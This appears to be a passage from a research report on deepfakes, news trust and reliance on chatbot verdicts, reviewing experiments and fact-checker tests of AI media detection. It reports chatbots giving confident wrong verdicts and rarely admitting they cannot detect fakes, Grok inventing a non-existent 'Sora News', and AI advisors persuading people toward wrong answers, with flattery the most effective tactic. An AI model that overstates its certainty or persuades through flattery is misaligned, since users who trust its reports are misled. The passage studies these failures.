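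*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to make a random half of participants doubt whether pictures are real, to see how this affected their behavior. The participants were 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, half were quizzed on three pairs of pictures and tried to say which ones AI had generated. The others saw similar but entirely real pictures and guessed which countries they came from.

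Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of its questions right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers, while the other group got 88% right. Afterwards, the AI group was 0.31 standard deviations more worried about misinformation. Their trust fell slightly for every outlet and platform in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Campante and colleagues (2025) first estimated the average fall at 0.1 standard deviations, then revised it to 0.05 in the 2026 version.

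Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of their visits and subscriptions. Over the first three days, the AI quiz raised visits by 2.5%, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. After the fifth day, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Five months later, subscribers who had taken the AI quiz were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions. Of every 1,000 subscribers, roughly 40 would have cancelled without the quiz, and about 11 of those stayed because of it, though the true number could be as low as 3 or as high as 21.

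Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and value an outlet less the more its reports vary from the truth. AI fakes increase that variation for every source, but a trustworthy outlet can filter out some of the fakes, so its variation rises less. Suppose the newspaper's variation starts at 4 and social media's at 6. If fakes add 6 to social media and half as much to the newspaper, the newspaper rises to 7 and social media to 12. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less, but they have more reason to read it because its advantage over social media has grown from 2 to 5.

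Other explanations for the extra visits fit less well. The AI quiz didn't lead people to read more articles about AI, and the extra visits didn't come through social media. A difficult quiz alone didn't seem to increase visits either, since readers in the other group who found their quiz hard visited no more than those who found it easy. That comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers didn't assign difficulty at random.

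The size of the effect depended on existing habits. Heavy readers, who averaged about 11 visits a day, made roughly one extra visit every four days after the AI quiz. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, didn't change. Doubt seems to have strengthened existing reading habits without creating new ones. About 94% of participants were subscribers, and participants' average trust in the newspaper was 2.9 out of 3. People who seldom read their local paper, or who distrust it, might react quite differently.

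It is also unclear how long the doubt lasts. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the treatment on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. Lasting worry therefore probably doesn't explain why subscribers didn't cancel. Some may have thought about the value of a newspaper just once, when they might otherwise have cancelled.

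This experiment is the best evidence for any of the four responses, and it suggests that loyal readers, at least, turn to established outlets rather than give up. Trust fell while use rose, so surveys of trust can mislead. But the researchers tracked only visits to one newspaper, not questions to chatbots, so the same readers may also have asked AI more often. Under the model, they would have done so if they thought a chatbot resisted fakes better than their other sources.

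The same team has since run a larger trial with videos. The registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes about 150,000 subscribers in three equal groups. One group received an article and quiz about spotting deepfake videos, another received a different article, and the third received no email. The trial ended in October 2025, and the registration lists no results. The trial's main outcomes are again reading and subscribing to the newspaper, so it won't show whether people who doubt a video ask a chatbot about it.

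## How much weight people give AI verdicts, and what it does to their judgment

If the voter does ask a chatbot about the mayor's clip, psychologists can measure how much the reply changes her judgment. They have a standard method, which they developed to study advice between people.

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) gives an estimate alone, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between her first estimate and the advice that she moves:

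weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the voter first thinks it 70% likely that the clip is genuine. The chatbot puts the chance at 20%, and she revises her estimate to 45%. She has moved 25 of the 50 points between her first estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, even though the agreement may make her more confident.

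An average weight can also hide large differences between people. If half the voters in a town adopt the chatbot's answer and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved halfway toward it. In the first case, a wrong answer would completely mislead half the voters and have no effect on the rest.

### ChatGPT against fellow students

Fu and Hanaki (2024, last revised February 2026) used this method in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* to study how people detect AI-written news. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka each read 30 short Japanese articles. People wrote ten of the articles, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote ten, and GPT-2 continued the other ten from human-written openings. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written and earned more for accurate estimates. After each first estimate,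 45 students saw an estimate from GPT-4, a much later OpenAI model, and 42 saw one from another student in the experiment.

GPT-4 and the students gave almost equally accurate advice. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, GPT-4 averaged 0.721 and the students 0.719, so both missed by about 28 percentage points on average. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.603. But the students gave GPT-4's advice an average weight of 0.592 and one another's 0.326. At those weights, a student who started at 40% and saw advice of 80% would end at about 64% if the advice came from GPT-4 and about 53% if it came from a fellow student.

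That gap doesn't prove that the students relied on GPT-4 too much. When two estimates are about equally good, giving each a weight of 0.5 usually works best, because some of their errors cancel out. By that standard, the students gave GPT-4's advice slightly too much weight and one another's far too little. Their accuracy rose from 0.703 to 0.734 with GPT-4's advice and from 0.713 to 0.727 with other students' advice. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger gain mainly to GPT-4's better advice. But that advice was only 0.002 more accurate on average, so the students' neglect of one another's estimates probably mattered too.

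In 2025 Fu and Hanaki ran a follow-up with 133 more students. Some saw advice from linguists at Japanese universities, some saw advice from GPT-4, and the rest saw estimates from students in the earlier sessions.

| Source of advice | Year | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 0.592 | 0.721 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 0.326 | 0.719 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.551 | 0.692 |
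| GPT-4 | 2025 | 0.505 | 0.722 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 0.322 | 0.716 |

In 2025 the students gave the most weight to the linguists, whose advice was the least accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to the linguists because Fu and Hanaki didn't pay them for accuracy, but the students didn't know this. The students seem to have favoured sources that sounded qualified, whether machine or professor, over people like themselves. The voter's alternative to a chatbot is usually a reporter or a forensic examiner rather than another voter, so the linguists are the more useful comparison.

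Students also gave GPT-4 less weight in 2025 than in the main experiment. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed. However, the two groups were different students, and the 2025 group answered questions about their beliefs before the task instead of after it.

Students who expected their source to do well gave it more weight, but those who used ChatGPT often in daily life did not rely on it more. This fits the wider pattern in which familiarity, trust and reliance do not necessarily increase together.

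These experiments differ considerably from the case of the mayor's clip. The students judged text, not recordings, and GPT-2 writes far less convincingly than current models. The advice was only a number, so the students had no reasoning to accept or dispute. GPT-4's task also differed slightly from theirs, because it was prompted to judge how "real" the news was, while they estimated how much of it a person had written. Viewers might rely on AI more when judging a video, because spotting a fake seems technical, or less, because they trust their own eyes.

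### Paying for an AI detector

People may accept free advice without valuing it much, so Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, asked 158 students to bid for help with a similar task. Each student judged 22 articles, most of which began with human writing and continued with text from GPT-2 or the newer GPT-4o. Depending on their group, students could buy a chat with a detector built on GPT-4o or with another student.

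Before each half of the task, students stated the most they would pay for help with an article, up to 500 yen. The computer then drew a random price for each article. Students who had bid at least that much generally got the help and paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Under this rule, students do best by bidding what the help is worth to them, because a lower bid risks missing help that is worth the price and a higher bid risks overpaying.

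First bids for the AI detector averaged 202 yen in the group with GPT-2 articles and 207 yen in the group with GPT-4o articles, compared with 87 and 110 yen for a chat with another student. But access to the detector did not improve accuracy more than access to a fellow student did. With the GPT-4o articles, final accuracy averaged 0.677 in the detector group and 0.700 in the student-chat group. Both groups would have scored higher, at 0.725, by answering 50% every time.

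In a separate test, GPT-4o beat the students' unaided estimates on GPT-2's text but did worse than the students on text it had written itself. The students had expected it to do much better on its own text than it did. People often assume that a system that makes fakes must be good at catching them, which is partly why Fu and Hanaki had predicted that the AI detector would help more than a peer.

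Halfway through, the students saw how much their estimates had improved with help and without it. Seeing these results did not significantly change their bids for the detector, which then averaged 213 and 244 yen. When Fu and Hanaki asked at the end who was better at the task, the students with access to the detector thought less of AI than they had at the start, but they may have lost faith only during the second half, after placing their last bids.

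### Why distrust of people might favour machines

A voter who thinks reporters serve their owners and fact-checkers serve a party may see a chatbot as having no side. Psychologists call the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective and accurate because they are machines the machine heuristic. This could explain Molina and Sundar's early finding that people who tend to distrust others are more likely to trust content that machines generate or moderate.

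That finding supports substitution only indirectly. It compares people with different general outlooks, and someone who has always distrusted other people may differ in many ways from someone who recently stopped trusting video. It also concerns distrust of people, not of recordings.

People trusted cameras for much the same reason that they might trust chatbots, which is that machines seem neutral. The effect of fakes on trust in chatbots may therefore depend on what viewers blame. If they blame the person who made a fake, they can go on thinking of machines as neutral, and a chatbot may seem more trustworthy to them than any human witness. If they blame AI itself, they also lose some of their belief that machines are neutral, and they could come to distrust chatbots too.

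A later experiment by Sundar and other researchers shows how such beliefs can cancel out. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (2026) describes how 291 people in the United States saw six news headlines in simulated social media posts. A label said that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had checked the post. Some participants read that other information contradicted the post, some that its wording was suspicious, and some got no explanation.

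Overall, participants trusted the AI and human checkers equally. They assumed AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgment. They thought AI was better at spotting warning signs in the wording and humans were better at piecing together evidence from several sources. Mengqi Liao, who led the study, thinks this explains why simple comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers give inconsistent results.

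Checking the mayor's clip for odd shadows or a flickering hand resembles the scanning that people think machines do well, while finding out who was in the restaurant resembles the work they leave to humans. A voter who sees the clip as a technical puzzle may therefore ask a chatbot, and one who sees it as a story about the mayor may wait for the newspaper.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

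Older studies differ on whether people give more weight to advice from an algorithm or a human. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people rely less on an algorithm than on a human, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which people give the algorithm more weight. Fu and Hanaki review this work and conclude that neither is a fixed bias. Castelo and colleagues found that aversion is stronger when a task seems subjective, so the same voter might accept a chatbot's verdict on whether a clip is genuine but ignore its advice on whether the mayor deserves another term.

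How much weight people give AI advice also depends on whether they find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first two experiments, the researchers instructed an AI advisor to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

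When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed helpful AI advisors 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, consistently unhelpful advisors persuaded them 48% of the time and helpful ones 38%. Participants could not reliably tell a good advisor from a bad one after five minutes of argument alone. Their reliance on AI generally started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

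People can start out appreciating an algorithm and become averse to it once they catch it making mistakes. This may reconcile much of the older research, because the attitude a study finds would depend partly on whether the researchers reveal the mistakes.

In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors, who were other participants, 65% of the time. A good record also helped AI advisors more than human ones. As in the Japanese experiments, the human advisors were not experts, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI to a qualified person.

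Jones and colleagues also found that conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Fu and Hanaki's weights may therefore understate the influence of a chatbot that can explain itself and answer objections. Flattery, which has nothing to do with whether the advice is right, was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a clip usually gets little feedback on whether the answer was right. A voter may learn the truth if a reporter traces the file, but only after the election. Nobody will ever investigate most of the clips she asks about, so she might keep relying on a poor advisor for years, or abandon a good one because of a single mistake that made the news.

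### When the AI's answer is wrong or uncertain

Relying on AI verdicts helps people only if it brings their beliefs closer to the truth. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this using ChatGPT 3.5. In March 2023, the researchers showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. A further group in 2024 brought the total to 2,159 participants. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

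ChatGPT was good at rejecting false headlines and bad at confirming true ones:

| ChatGPT's answer | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Participants who had to read ChatGPT's answers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw only the headlines. Their discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But ChatGPT's mistakes clearly misled them, lowering belief in the four true headlines it called false by 12.8 points and raising belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about by 9.1 points.

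A chatbot's "I can't tell" may therefore do some harm. If the voter already suspects that the mayor's clip is fake, she may take that answer as a sign that the clip could well be genuine.

Human-written fact-checks, which the researchers presented as ordinary fact-checking information without mentioning AI, raised discernment by 18 points. Nearly all the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. The comparison with ChatGPT was partly unequal, because each human check gave a clear and correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT was often unsure. The group who saw the human checks also took part a year later than the others. The experiment shows the value of being right about true stories as well as false ones, but it does not show that readers prefer human fact-checkers.

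Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers. They were 29 percentage points more likely to believe a false headline when they looked at ChatGPT's correct warning than when they didn't. The warnings probably didn't cause this, because people chose which ones to read. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong. As with requests to Grok, consulting an AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it.

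These results come from an old chatbot that couldn't look up recent news, so the later experiment with Grok and Perplexity, in which AI fact-checks did make beliefs more accurate, is a better guide to current systems. The older study still shows that the effect of AI fact-checks can depend heavily on the kind of mistake the chatbot makes.

### Judging without the chatbot

Even a chatbot that is always right could leave people worse at judging for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 American and British adults through three sessions over four weeks. They judged news headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated. Participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and finally judged new items alone.

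The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of conversations. The researchers had already removed the six items that their system misjudged, so the study shows how readily people accept correct advice but not how often they would accept an error.

Worryingly, in the test straight after the last session's chatbot conversations, participants' accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower than in the same test four weeks earlier. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study, but both tests followed chatbot conversations.

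The test at the start of each session is better evidence of lasting harm, because participants hadn't just used the chatbot. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. People may have grown tired or leaned on the chatbot during each session, then largely recovered before the next.

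The study also had no group that did the same tests without a chatbot. Boredom alone could make people careless by the third session, particularly near its end. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a group to find out whether the chatbot caused the decline.

Almost all of the decline in accuracy after chatbot use came from fakes. Accuracy on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. Participants were therefore accepting more fakes rather than becoming more cynical about everything. That would make sense if they had come to expect the chatbot to catch fakes for them, but also if they were tired and had stopped looking for flaws.

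People may not notice such a decline. The researchers classed 27% of participants as "Progressive Learners", who began sceptical of the AI and later said it was teaching them, even though the group as a whole was getting worse on the tests after chatbot use.

The researchers suggest that chatbots could teach better by asking questions instead of giving answers. In their data, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but they were also better before they talked to the chatbot, and that correlation was stronger (0.46). The questions may have taught them something that lasted between sessions, or the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who already gave thoughtful replies. An experiment that assigned the two styles at random could settle this.

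### Friendly chatbots and the choice to check

Participants in most of these experiments couldn't look anything up. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could use any source they liked while answering six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot gave each person the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. Its tone was warm and enthusiastic, with emojis, for a random half of the participants and neutral for the rest. A browser extension recorded which websites people visited.

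Being able to check the chatbot's answers protected only some users, because many people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never visited one. Whether someone checked depended much more on the person than on the question, and whether the chatbot was right made no clear difference. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere.

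When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with it but had no significant effect on their accuracy. Both can be true because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Few participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to believe it, and some of those who did found its cheerfulness off-putting.

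Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. People who doubted that a chatbot could handle the question rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Like the scepticism that deepfake warnings produce, these doubts made people believe less without helping them much to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary web searches were not linked to better accuracy, but people who tended to consult other AI tools did better. Yazan and colleagues recommend using a second AI as a check. The data don't show that this helps, because people who consult several AI tools may differ from others in skill or effort, and the same person was no more accurate when they consulted more AI sources than usual. Web search may work better for other questions, since the researchers chose ones on which web sources often disagree.

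### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that randomly exposed people to synthetic media and then measured how much they relied on an AI advisor. Existing studies examine either how fakes lead to doubt or how an AI's answer affects a person's judgment.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues | Warnings about deepfakes | Belief in genuine videos | Fakes to doubt |
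| Campante and colleagues | A quiz about AI pictures | Trust in news and newspaper use | Fakes to doubt, then to news |
| Fu and Hanaki | Source of advice | Weight of advice | AI answer to judgment |
| Jones and colleagues | Advisor's record and feedback | Changed answers | AI answer to judgment |
| Penn State | AI or human label, and explanation | Trust in the fact-checker | AI answer to trust |
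| DeVerna and colleagues | Access to fact-checks | Belief and willingness to share | AI answer to judgment |
| Rani and colleagues | Nothing between groups | Accuracy with and without AI | AI answer to judgment |
| Yazan and colleagues | Chatbot's warmth and correctness | Agreement, accuracy and checking | AI answer to judgment |

The study of bids for a detector comes closest to linking the two steps, because some students faced much more convincing fakes than others. If convincing fakes made people rely more on AI, the students with GPT-4o articles should have bid more for the detector in the second half, after struggling with the first. They bid 244 yen on average, compared with 213 yen for those with GPT-2 articles, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't compare people who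 have seen fakes with people who haven't, because every student saw them.

A proper test would need human advisors as well as AI ones, because fakes may make people doubt themselves. In the bidding study, students who overrated their own accuracy bid less for help of either kind, so someone who has just failed to spot several fakes may want more help from anyone. Suppose that seeing fakes raised the average weight people gave a chatbot's advice from 0.50 to 0.60, and the weight they gave a reporter's from 0.55 to 0.65. An experiment that measured only the chatbot's weight would show people relying more on AI, as substitution predicts, but not that their reliance on the reporter had risen by the same amount.

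## How well AI advisors tell real recordings from fake ones

A chatbot could answer the voter's question about the mayor's clip by inspecting the picture, searching for reports about the clip, reading a provenance mark, or running the clip through a program built to detect synthetic media. A provenance mark is a signed record or embedded watermark that shows where a media file came from. The four methods differ greatly in what they can establish, but the voter may not be able to tell from the reply which one the chatbot used.

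### Inspecting the picture

A chatbot given only the clip has to look for visible flaws, and good fakes now have few. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make 20 videos supporting false claims that had spread online. They showed each chatbot every video with and without Sora's visible logo, asking once "is this real" and once "is this AI-generated".

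| Chatbot | Failures without the logo | Failures with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The Sora logo didn't always help chatbots identify fake videos. Grok attributed one video with the logo to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted as real a fake video, without the logo, of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, and said that news sources confirmed the arrest or were consistent with it.

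NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures, so these failure rates are slightly harsh. The test included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have scored perfectly. OpenAI has discontinued Sora since the test.

The chatbots rarely warned users that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of NewsGuard's tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. ChatGPT usually gave a confident verdict instead. When NewsGuard asked OpenAI about the results, a spokesman acknowledged that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

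*Can You Trust What You See?* tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) on 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and on 1,200 AI-generated versions of the same scenes. None of the models called a real photograph fake, but they also accepted most of the fakes as real. On average they caught 97.6% of the pictures from the generator that was easiest to detect and only 5.9% from the hardest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 7% of those. Ordinary people caught nearly half, though they also rejected more than a third of the real photographs.

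The models called pictures "real" almost regardless of whether they were photographs or came from the best generators, so that answer was very weak evidence. Every picture they called "fake" in this test was fake. That may not hold for the mayor's clip, because the test used still images of everyday objects, and Grok has repeatedly called compressed footage of a politician fake.

All four models were also less accurate when they stated higher confidence. Three never answered "unsure", and GPT-5.1 did so on 9 of its 1,400 pictures. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second chatbot is a poor check on the first. The voter would do better to ask another person, since people's errors in this study were largely unrelated to the models'.

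Video is at least as hard. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* tested ten general-purpose models on short, silent clips of wars, disasters and other crises. The researchers made the fakes by giving video generators the first frame and a description of each real clip, so every fake began with a genuine image of the scene. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63.4% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips recognised. Guessing scores 50%. Gemini's score ranged from 74.5% for the easiest generator to 54.3% for the hardest, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

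Those fakes resemble one that a person might make of the mayor from a real photograph of the restaurant. The researchers also picked out 633 generated videos that all five of their human reviewers had labelled real. Gemini was least helpful with these videos, scoring 54.7%, although they were the ones viewers most needed help with.

### When a chatbot rejects something genuine

The voter also needs to know how often chatbots reject genuine material. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,527 images, but the models had to judge whether the facts supported the situation shown rather than whether the image was genuine. An AI-generated picture of a documented event therefore counted as supported. The models first judged the images alone, and some then judged them with tools for searching the web, finding similar images and reading sources.

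| Model | Supported images accepted, alone | With tools | Refuted images rejected, alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6% | 83.8% | 72.2% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.6% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.7% | 29.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected more than 70% of the images that the facts supported, and searching hardly helped. In the study of legal evidence, the closely related Gemini 3 Pro never labeled a real photograph as fake. Much of this contrast is probably because the models were asked different questions. A model asked whether a picture is AI-generated may accept it after finding no flaws, while a model asked whether the facts support it may reject it after finding no evidence. If so, a voter could get opposite answers about the same clip by asking "Is this AI?" and "Did this happen?"

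Whether a recording is fake and whether the event it shows happened are separate questions. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* is about a picture of a player supposedly paying tribute to 168 people killed in an attack on a school. The picture was fake, but genuine photographs from March 2026 show members of Iran's national team holding school bags in memory of the victims. Someone who learned only that the picture was AI-generated might wrongly conclude that no such tribute took place. Similarly, if a clip of a mayor taking a bribe were fake, that wouldn't show he had never taken one.

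Chatbots sometimes misjudge both where footage was recorded and whether an image is real when assessing media from the same event. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that after a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026, Grok described genuine footage of the fire as coming from Tel Aviv and a real photograph of it as AI-generated.

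The newer models in the table are clearly better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash called real recordings fake and fake ones real at fairly similar rates. But none of the tests here, even this October 2026 study, included Astra, which OpenAI's help pages describe as the company's latest model.

### Searching for reports

A search can sometimes settle questions that inspecting the recording can't. If the mayor's clip appeared online three years ago, it can't show a bribe from last week. A search may also find independent pictures of the same occasion. When PolitiFact checked the video of Netanyahu ordering coffee, for example, it found that the café had posted other images of the visit.

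In tests by Wang and colleagues, search tools improved the models' reasons much more than their verdicts. Without tools, GPT-5.5 gave a correct verdict with adequate evidence for only 3.7% of the images. With tools, it did so for 50.5%, although its verdicts were only slightly more accurate. The added evidence makes the answers more useful to a voter who can follow it herself. Even with tools, though, correct verdicts often lacked a good reason. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the answers, so the exact figures depend on one AI's standard for adequate evidence.

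A model that searches for evidence can be misled by a reliable report about the right person and place but a different year or event. For example, a report that the mayor dined at the restaurant in June isn't evidence of what happened there in October.

Beginning in February 2026, Full Fact tested how chatbots handle fresh claims by asking neutral questions about them just before publishing its own fact-checks, then again afterward. Its reporters questioned Grok 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five months, they logged 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Several entries cover more than one chatbot.

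In many cases a chatbot accepted an AI-generated picture as real. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all mistook a fake image of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one. But in about ten of the 33 cases before publication, chatbots attributed real footage to the wrong place or event. Two Gemini models and Grok misidentified a video of a Russian gas explosion as a fire in Belfast. Even a perfect synthetic media detector would have missed that mistake, because the footage was genuine.

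Only one entry on the pre-publication list was a genuine video that a chatbot called AI-generated. Gemini 3.1 Pro misjudged footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, and did so again after Full Fact had published its article. This doesn't show that such errors are rare, because fact-checkers mostly examine doubtful claims, so the chatbots had fewer chances to reject a genuine, accurately described recording.

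After the articles came out, every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer, but two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

OpenAI and Google both objected to the test. OpenAI said that the developer channel Full Fact used differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that links to social media posts are not the same as the image or video files. A chatbot given only a link may never receive the image or video itself. Google said the models were out of date and that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. Gemini could find or reproduce the right answer by then, so the retest doesn't show whether it would have done so before anyone published one.

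### Why breaking news is hardest

DFRLab collected about 130,000 posts that Grok published about the war between Israel and Iran from 12 to 15 June 2025. Nearly half dealt with misinformation and verification. One fake video of a wrecked airport had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of Grok's replies said it showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Including replies that placed the damage at another airport, 34% accepted the video as real. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so two people who asked the same question could come away with opposite beliefs, each thinking that an AI had checked. Some replies also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

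Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note's earliest known appearance, and used it 67 times to label the video inauthentic. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the people who wrote the note. A chatbot can spread a correct answer very quickly once someone has found it, but finding it may take hours.

Accurate news can lead a chatbot to accept a fake recording. Grok vouched for a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN were reporting real events in the war. Those reports made such a scene plausible, but they weren't about the video. People who make fakes have good reason to choose subjects already in the news. If a local paper had reported that police were investigating the mayor for bribery, a chatbot might treat that report as support for a clip of the mayor taking a bribe. The report does make a bribe more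 likely, but a faker could also use it to choose a story people are ready to believe.

The number of sources a chatbot finds can also mislead. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe how AI-generated pictures fooled international newsrooms, including their employer, the German broadcaster DW. After journalists suspected several images from the news agency SalamPix, media companies searched their content and found many more. A chatbot that found one of those pictures on five respected sites might count five confirmations, even though all five sites had relied on the same agency. Likewise, a hundred posts repeating the mayor's denial would add no evidence beyond the denial itself.

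Chatbots' mistakes can add to the false information about a recording. In July 2025 Grok misidentified a new photograph of a girl in Gaza as a 2014 image of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that people who spread the false date cited Grok's answer as evidence. Grok corrected itself in some replies and then repeated the error in others. A later search could find posts that only repeat a chatbot's mistake.

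Grok sometimes withheld judgment. During the 2025 war, a popular post claimed that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was secretly working for Israel and had found safety there. The post's author had made the same accusation before as an April Fool's joke. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that Grok consistently said it couldn't verify it. The post had no video that could have seemed like proof, but the same answer would have been right for many of the war's clips.

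### Better evidence or better models

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that compared how far extra reasoning, web search and better evidence improve models' fact-checking. DeVerna, who also led the earlier experiment with ChatGPT and headlines, worked with three colleagues to test 15 models. The models had to predict how PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims on its six-step scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

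The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating and what share of the claims deserving that rating it identified. Macro F1 averages the scores for all six ratings, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common one right.

Models relying on their training scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average but sometimes lowered them slightly. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often found nothing useful. When the researchers gave the models relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best-performing setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

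That jump is much larger than anything the stronger models achieved, but this is partly because the summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict. The study shows that models can use a good fact-check when they have one and often fail to find one themselves, but it doesn't show that they could write one.

It also tested written claims, mostly old ones, and the researchers warn that performance on breaking news could be worse. The database would have nothing on the mayor's clip until the reporter finished tracing the file. A chatbot company might therefore do more to help the voter before the election by helping the reporter publish sooner than by releasing a better model.

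### Reading a provenance mark

Provenance marks make it easier to tell real recordings from fake ones, because a computer can look for a mark without judging whether the scene is plausible. There are two main kinds. Content Credentials are signed metadata, attached to a file, that record the camera or program that made it and any later edits. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture or sound itself. It carries less information than Content Credentials but is more likely to survive when people copy and share the file.

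Google and OpenAI both let the public check for these marks. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app checks one file at a time and allows each person about ten checks of each type per day. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes Verify, a public tool that OpenAI launched for images on 19 May and extended to audio on 31 July.

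| | Google's check in Gemini | OpenAI's Verify |
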